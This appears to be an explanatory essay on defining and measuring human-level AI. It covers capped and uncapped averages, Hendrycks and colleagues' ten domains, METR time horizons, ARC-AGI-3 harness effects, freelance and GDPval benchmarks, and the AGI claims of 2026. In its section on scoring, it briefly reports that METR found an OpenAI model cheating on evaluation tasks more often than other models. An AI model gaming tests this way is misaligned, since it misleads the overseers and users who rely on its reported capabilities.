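|---|---|---|
| Any skill | the first skill reaches human level | 2022 |
| Most skills | more than half of the skills do | 2026 |
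| Average that credits surplus | the average score reaches human level, and scores above human level count in full | about 2027.4 |
| Four of five | at least 80 percent of the skills do | 2029 |
| Capped average | the average reaches human level, and no skill counts for more than human level | 2036 |
| All skills | the last skill does | 2036 |

Four of these dates can be found just by counting the skills that have reached human level. The first skill reaches it in 2022, the third (which makes a majority) in 2026, the fourth in 2029 and the fifth in 2036.

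An average also depends on how fast each skill improves. Let 100 be the human level, and let every skill gain the same number of points, *r*, each year. A skill that reaches human level in year *T* then has a score of 100 + *r*(*t* − *T*) in year *t*. The average of the five scores is 100 + *r*(*t* − *M*), where *M* is the average of the five dates:

*M* = (2022 + 2024 + 2026 + 2029 + 2036) / 5 = 10,137 / 5 = 2027.4

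The average score reaches 100 when *t* equals *M*, whatever the value of *r*.

If *r* is 5, the five scores at that moment are 127, 117, 107, 92 and 57. The three leading skills are 51 points above 100 in total, and the two lagging skills are 51 points below, so the average is 100. Capping each score at 100 lowers the average to 89.8. Because leading skills can then no longer offset lagging ones, the capped average cannot reach 100 until the fifth skill does in 2036.

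Crediting surplus lets AI reach "human level" by getting better at what it already does best. If the first skill improved twice as fast as the others, the uncapped average would reach 100 in 2026.5, almost a year earlier, even though the lagging skills improved no faster than before. The result also depends on the units. If arithmetic were scored by speed, ordinary computers would have passed the human average long ago on that skill alone.

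Some composite scores have no human level to reach. The research group Epoch AI gives each leading model a single capability score, and the highest rose from 126 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These scores are useful for ranking models, but they don't show how either model compares with a person.

Most published definitions use one of the rules in the table. Morris and colleagues' levels and Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI use "most", while Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI uses "all". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel combines two rules by requiring an AI to manage 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation. A forecasting question that requires one system to pass several tests also uses "all".

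Requiring a system to meet the standard on every skill is strict, even when the standard for each skill is modest. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their mental abilities as matching at least half of their human sample, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). Human abilities are positively correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, only about one person in eleven would.

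### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied a capped average to real systems. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory that the paper borrows.

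The paper's reference person does not need a degree. A full score represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, but without the combined knowledge of all educated people. The paper leaves out physical skills and professional know-how, and it does not try to predict which jobs AI will automate.

Most major IQ tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of cognitive abilities. It comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement, from McGrew's earlier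 list of sixteen and made their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 of the 100 points.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
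| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
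| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The paper describes tasks for each narrow ability, often with sample questions and a pass mark, and anyone can grade a system by hand. To test memory storage, for example, a grader might give the AI a phone number or a short story, let it take in about 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask it about the number or story in a new session with outside tools switched off.

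Other rules combine abilities within the domains. In science, an AI earns one point for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points for proficiency in two or all three. In visual reasoning, it earns two points if it is proficient at every skill on a list that includes mental rotation and reading charts, and otherwise none. An AI can therefore get full marks in science despite being weak in one subject, and no points in visual reasoning despite being proficient at several of the skills.

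GPT-5 earned full marks in two domains and none in long-term memory storage. It had reached human level by the "any" rule but not by "most" or "all".

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Nobody can check this prediction against an official score, because by August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent that people quote therefore dates from October 2025. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it had a good harness, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100.

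### What the equal weights and caps assume

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they did not want to guess which matter most in a machine. Among people, skill at unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, so an IQ test has good reason to emphasise it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same may not hold for AI. Equal weights are still a judgement, since they count speed on simple tasks as much as reasoning.

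The choice of domains also sets the weights. McGrew's earlier list had a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, but the new framework splits it into two domains, so long-term memory counts for 20 points. With one long-term memory domain, and nine equal domains in all, GPT-5 would have scored about 61. The underlying theory limits the choice of skills but doesn't determine it, since *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and keeps only five domains, one of them sensory and motor ability.

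Vision counts for more than its nominal 10 points, because visual working memory is worth another four and image-based puzzles another two. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. They suspect that weak perception explains much of what looks like weak reasoning. If so, the framework deducts points for the same weakness in several places.

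The caps mean that extraordinary ability adds no more to the total than good ability. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so no later advance in that subject can raise its total. This suits a definition based on versatility, but it would be a poor way to measure economic value or danger, which may depend on one extreme skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer pandemics or AI able to attack infrastructure might arrive before AGI.

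### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list of abilities is not exhaustive, that the examples are in English and tied to one culture, that other weights could be reasonable, and that two graders may reach different scores. They also warn that the total could mislead. An AI that scored 90 but had no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

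Fourati thinks the average itself is the mistake, because strong domains can make up for one that has failed completely. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity only the weakest score matters, which is equivalent to the "all" rule. Fourati averaged the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58 percent (one point above the paper's current figure) to 24, and GPT-4's fell from 27 to 7.

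Much of GPT-5's fall comes from its single zero, on memory storage. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 16 percent. Replacing them with one thousandth would have given about 31 percent, and a memory storage score of 30 percent would have given about 55. Fourati also observes that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 10 and 18 percent. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities.

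His objection affects partial scores but not the threshold itself. With every domain capped, the ordinary average and every other average in his family reach 100 only when all ten domains do. Below that, the choice of average matters: a system with 57 points can be more than halfway there or barely a quarter of the way.

*a bad definition of agi*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues' ban on outside tools. They call using a strength to cover a weakness a "capability contortion", such as searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. The post questions why they still let GPT-5 reason in writing before it answers, which uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic. It also describes a hypothetical AI made of four separate parts, each stupid alone but together as able as a person, which would fail the test because of how it was built.

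The objection is strong if human level concerns only performance, because an employer does not care whether a clerk remembers a case or looks it up in good notes. The ban also has a large effect on the score, since full marks for memory storage alone would have raised GPT-5 from 57 to 67. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that the workarounds take a lot of computation and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. But if the workarounds do fail on such tasks, a test made of week-long tasks would expose the weakness without a ban.

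Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Some of this framework's pass marks come from human results, such as 86 percent on a logic test, but others are round numbers. The minimum for SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, is 80 percent, but Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9 percent on a subset of it. Other standards are well above ordinary ability. Full marks for reasoning require a result in the top tenth of the population on a pattern test, and full marks for mathematics require university calculus. Many well-educated adults would score below 100, though the paper gives no total for any person.

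Todd makes a different criticism, guessing that even a score of 100 would not be enough for AGI because some abilities are hard to test. Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking, may be one of them. It is among Burnell and colleagues' ten abilities but has no domain of its own here.

### The slowest skill

Under the "all" rule or a capped average, AI reaches human level only when its slowest skill does, however quickly the others improve. If the fifth skill in the example reached human level in 2046 instead of 2036, both dates would be ten years later. The uncapped average would be two years later, at 2029.4, and the other dates would not change.

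Uncertainty pushes the strict date back further. If each of ten skills independently has a 95 percent chance of reaching human level by a certain year, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 percent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Skills often improve together, which raises this figure, but never above the chance for the least likely skill.

Khoja and Hiscott consider long-term memory storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others, including hallucinations and weak vision, but think lasting memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, estimated a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in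 that forecast.

He forecasts a score above 95, which is easier to reach than 100. A model with full marks elsewhere would need only a little over half the points for memory storage. In the five-skill example, with five points of progress a year, the capped average would reach 95 in 2031, when the slowest skill would still be at 75 and five years short of human level.

A weakness in one skill matters so much because most jobs use several skills at once. To settle claims, a claims handler has to recall what a claimant told her last month, which garage inflates its bills and how her manager decided a similar case. An AI with no lasting memory could read policies and draft letters better than she does and still get these things wrong. Current models stop learning when their training ends, as Khoja and Hiscott explain, so whatever an AI picks up on the job is lost unless it is in the text the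 model is working from.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies this idea by combining a system's abilities so that the weak ones largely decide how well it suits a task. The systems it tested were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, working out how to use means to an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Because this order was much the same for every system, an employer could not have avoided the weaknesses by switching suppliers, and several AI systems working together might have shared them.

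People have weak skills too, but they tend to notice them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* gives the example of a procrastinating student who works twice as hard after getting a D. An AI that cannot tell when it is failing will not ask for help or check its work when it should, so the employer has to pay someone to check the work.

An AI that lacks a skill may still be able to do a job, because employers can reorganise the work. If an AI can't remember one day's work the next, a firm might have it write a summary each evening and read it the next morning, much as nurses hand over patients between shifts. This works when what matters can be written down, and less well for skills learned through practice. But under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI that depended on such notes would get no credit for remembering, so it could do the whole job and still fall short of human level.

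## Measuring AI against human baselines

Before testers can compare an AI with people, they have to decide whether the AI may use notes, which people to test, how to pay them and what counts as success. These decisions affect the human baseline, which is the measured human performance they compare with the AI's score, as much as they affect the score itself.

### How testers check a claim of parity

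Testers choose tasks, pay people to attempt them, run the AI on them in a software harness, score both and compare the results. A different but reasonable choice at any step can change the conclusion.

The choice of tasks can greatly change a model's score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task each model can manage. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

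Testers then need to recruit people. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on its latest puzzle test, the foundation paid members of the public a fixed fee per session plus $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed past the hard games to try more of the easy ones, and the foundation discarded those sessions because it thought the players had misunderstood the incentive. METR instead hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and uses only the times of those who succeed. If three of five engineers give up on a task and the other two finish in four hours, it counts as a four-hour task. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample is very small and biased towards its own peers.

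The testing software, or harness, also affects results, even when testers try to keep everything else the same. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old harness and in the replacement, and two did significantly better in the old one. One of them, GPT-4o, managed nine-minute tasks in the old harness and six-minute tasks in the new one.

AI performance is hard to score when a model passes tasks by cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR estimated that the model could manage tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

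Finally, the comparison depends on how much each side may spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI get the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model would therefore beat a human researcher if each had $1,000 to spend, but lose if each had $10,000.

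### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series, regards intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The test therefore counts the actions a player takes to finish each level on first seeing the game.

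An AI's score for a level is the square of the human baseline divided by the AI's own number of actions:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent and an AI that takes 100 scores 1 percent. An AI that beats the baseline can earn at most 115 percent for the level. Later levels count for more than early ones, and no game can contribute more than 100 percent.

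To find *h*, the foundation brought 486 people to a test centre in San Francisco and had about ten of them try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first used the second-best player's count but switched to the median because one lucky run could set the baseline.

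The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people solved each game. In the data that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, succeeded. Everyone who tried one game solved it, while only two of fourteen people solved another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

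A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between humans at 100 percent and AI below 1 percent "basically p-hacking", because the rules guarantee a high human score and penalize anything below it. The complaint is fair about the headline comparison, but an average person would still have scored far higher than the best AI model in March 2026, which scored 0.5 percent. The rules also make a perfect score a higher standard than the median person, because an AI at 100 percent is as efficient as the median person *who completed the level*.

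In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to that standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a private set of games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says OpenAI based its declaration of the AGI era on that figure.

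The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers between moves. GPT-6 Astra reasons privately before each action. The standard harness discards that reasoning and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. The other harness keeps the reasoning from move to move and summarises the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With the standard harness, the stronger GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but with OpenAI's memory features it never scored below 96.7 percent.

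The foundation uses a standard harness so that every company's model faces the same conditions, which it thinks a real AGI should be able to cope with. It also worries that people can build their own intelligence into a harness. In the foundation's earlier trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on one game without help and 97.1 percent with a harness that researchers developed on other games in the public set, but the same harness did not help it at all on another game.

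For a comparison with people, though, 99.9 percent is the better figure. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, and the features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score were general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products. They included no strategy for these games. With those features, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize also tested the model in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. The human testers couldn't do this, so those results reflect the model and its tools together.

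The run that scored 99.9 percent was much more expensive than human play. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. If people solved the private games as often as the public ones, each game they solved cost about $35, including the $5 bonus, and the AI was about ten times as expensive. That would exceed the limit of five times human cost in LEAP's definition of AGI. The private games are harder, so people would probably solve fewer of them, and the true ratio may be lower.

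ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, so matching humans on them means matching humans at learning small, closed systems quickly. That is still much more than any AI could do in the spring.

### METR's time horizon

ARC-AGI-3 compares the actions of people and machines on the same games. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses time instead, defining a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. The horizon is not how long the AI itself works, which is usually several times less.

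METR gives each model several attempts at each task and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task in human time, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The two numbers *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β shows how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. To find the horizon at any other success rate, rearrange the formula:

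1/*p* − 1 = (*t* / *h*)^β

*t* = *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80 percent, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if the slope β is 1, and half of it if β is 2.

In May 2026 METR reported a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The first is a little over 5 times the second, a gap of about 2.4 doublings. If horizons double every 105 days, a model with an 80 percent horizon of 16 hours should arrive about eight months after Mythos Preview. METR's own estimates of the doubling time are 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which would make the delay about ten months or seven. If the human-level threshold is defined by a time horizon, choosing an 80 percent success rate instead of 50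 percent therefore moves its date by most of a year.

Employers often need more than 80 percent reliability. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a slope of about 0.84, and the same curve would put its 99 percent horizon at around four minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The four-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how much the horizon can shrink when more reliability is required.

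A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that are as long as its 50 percent horizon. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first third could confidently use the model for them, but the horizon alone does not identify them.

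#### What the curve depends on

The curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end affects the other. METR (2026) warns that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon. Better results on easy tasks can likewise lower the 50 percent horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. With some of those curves, the eight-month gap would be much smaller.

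The human times in the formula are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. By its analysis, 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

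Those models are also becoming too capable for the test. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for it, and by February 2026 METR (2026) was describing even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Timothy Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration that winter could have been a statistical artifact. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, which is why the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

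*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes, but above thirty minutes the relation was close to linear. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A forecaster who counts doublings, as in the eight-month figure above, treats the two jumps as equal, though this does less harm above thirty minutes.

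#### Horizons relative to people

METR's horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to 50 percent, even if human professionals would also succeed only half the time at that length. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative, which is to fit the same kind of curve to the human testers' results and find the task length at which people start to succeed more often than the AI.

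Suppose the curve for people has a midpoint *h*₁ and a slope β₁, and the AI's has *h*₂ and β₂. The curves cross where the two exponents are equal, which gives

ln *t* = (β₂ ln *h*₂ − β₁ ln *h*₁) / (β₂ − β₁)

Suppose people have a midpoint of 2 hours and a slope of 0.5, and an AI has a midpoint of 5 hours. People overtake the AI at 12.5 hours if its slope is 1, and at 488 hours if its slope is 0.6. The crossing point approaches infinity as the AI's slope approaches the human slope, which is how a Claude model could end up with a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years.

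The idea behind that number is sound, because a claim of parity compares AI with people, and a fixed 50 percent success rate is not based on human performance. But the number is too unreliable to plan around, because the method depends on how often people fail at long tasks, and METR has watched people finish only a handful of those.

### Paid work

In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours, and half took less than 12. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the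 freelancer's.

The best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, even though one of the two models at 21 percent outplayed most successful human testers at ARC-AGI-3.

In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers score 100 percent by definition because their work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first, and might do so on only half the projects. An AI could therefore equal a typical freelancer at a score well below 100 percent. The index does not include a second group of freelancers, so nobody knows whether 41.3 percent is already close to that point.

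OpenAI's GDPval, introduced a month before the Remote Labor Index, compares AI and humans more evenly. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own solutions. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the human one without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

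OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6 percent. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Parity on this scale is slightly above 50 percent, because ties count in the AI's favor. An AI as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so if judges called a tie in 20 percent of cases, it would win 40 percent, lose 40 percent, and "win or tie" 60 percent. GPT-5.4 lost only 17 percent of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless about two thirds of them were ties. By this measure AI has passed the typical professional on these tasks.

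In the autumn of 2025 the best score was 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the test of freelance projects. The gap is partly due to the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks take an expert about a day and end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects are longer and end in an animation, a working game or a three-dimensional model, and an agent could fail them by delivering a damaged file. The tests are also judged differently. On GDPval an AI gets credit whenever an expert prefers its version, even if neither version is quite good enough to use.

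### From test results to whole jobs

If test results carried over directly to jobs, the METR curve for Mythos Preview would predict about 80 percent success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

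In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work and that the gap is widening. The first claim is convincing, since the OpenAI agents were months newer than Mythos Preview and still did worse.

Some of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, and expects them to take longer than someone who does the work every day. A task that takes one of OpenAI's researchers three hours might take an outsider a full day, and would then count as an eight-hour task on METR's scale. Naam may therefore be comparing hours that represent different amounts of work.

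The rest of the gap comes from the tasks. A computer scores METR's tasks, so each must have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and also works best when success is easy to check. The tests therefore draw heavily on the kind of work that AI companies find easiest to train for. When METR had people review AI work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, the models did substantially worse.

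Many jobs consist largely of work that no program can check. Lee observes that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree over whether they were done well. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index address the checking problem by using human judges. But in both, the AI still starts with a finished brief, and getting the client to settle on a brief can be the harder part of a designer's job.

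METR has begun to test judgment directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), its November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both exercises are small, and METR's own employees helped to assess the results, but they measure judgment, which the time horizon leaves out.

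Even when an AI succeeds at a task half the time, its value to an employer depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a worker three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46 percent of the time, and the worker must redo the failures from scratch. If she can check the agent's work in half an hour, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours per task, and saves nearly a third of her time. If checking takes an hour and a half, she spends about 3.1 hours, which is more than if she had done the task herself. Programmers can often check code by running it, but an editor checking a report's accuracy may have to repeat much of the research.

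## Whether AI has already reached human level

In 2026, some well-informed people said that AI had reached human level, while others said that it almost had, that it had not, or that the question was a bad one. Most of them had seen the same test results. Some meant different things by "human level", and agreeing on a definition would end their dispute. Others disagreed about what AI can do, which only further evidence can settle.

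### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI.

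Brockman did not define AGI at the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Since this is a claim about how many people's definitions AI satisfies, an opinion poll would check it better than a test of the model.

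He had been more specific in April. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast interview, quotes him predicting an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He called this a floor, meaning a minimum level of ability across all such tasks.

Given that definition, it makes sense that he tied the "AGI era" to computer use, as Fortune (2026) reports. By his account, AI agents had spent the past two years relying mostly on connectors, which somebody had to write for each program. A model that reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program that a person can. Earlier models could do this to some extent, but Brockman told Stratechery that for him computer use had now "crossed the threshold". This is the strongest part of his case, but a model that can attempt a task may still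 do it badly. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, according to OpenAI's own figures. A model that fails more than half of such workflows has a low floor, although these figures alone do not show how people would do on the same work.

Brockman also answered the objection that current models cannot learn on the job. He told Stratechery that as long as a system learns and adapts to its user, it is a detail whether its memory is part of the model or a set of notes that it writes and rereads. This standard suits the human-level threshold, which concerns performance and not the means of achieving it. But he did not claim to have settled the factual question of whether notes are good enough for a job that lasts months.

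Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post that The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces. The post did not define AGI, but it mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 about to come online. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Huang's commercial interest does not make him wrong, but his post gives readers no way to check the claim.

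Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" that was "sort of" here, and saw no significance in declaring it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine that the term has more meaning for a company that has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

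### The argument in *Nature*

Four academics whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science made the fullest case that AI has already reached human level, seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

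Chen and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence, unless we hold machines to a stricter standard than people. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their argument. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think some cases are clear, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues think language models provide the same kind of evidence, often more of it than we would ask of a person.

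Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California. The lowest is passing the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and say which is the person. In a 2025 study, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They argue that leading models have met the first two tiers and need not meet the third, since hardly any person does.

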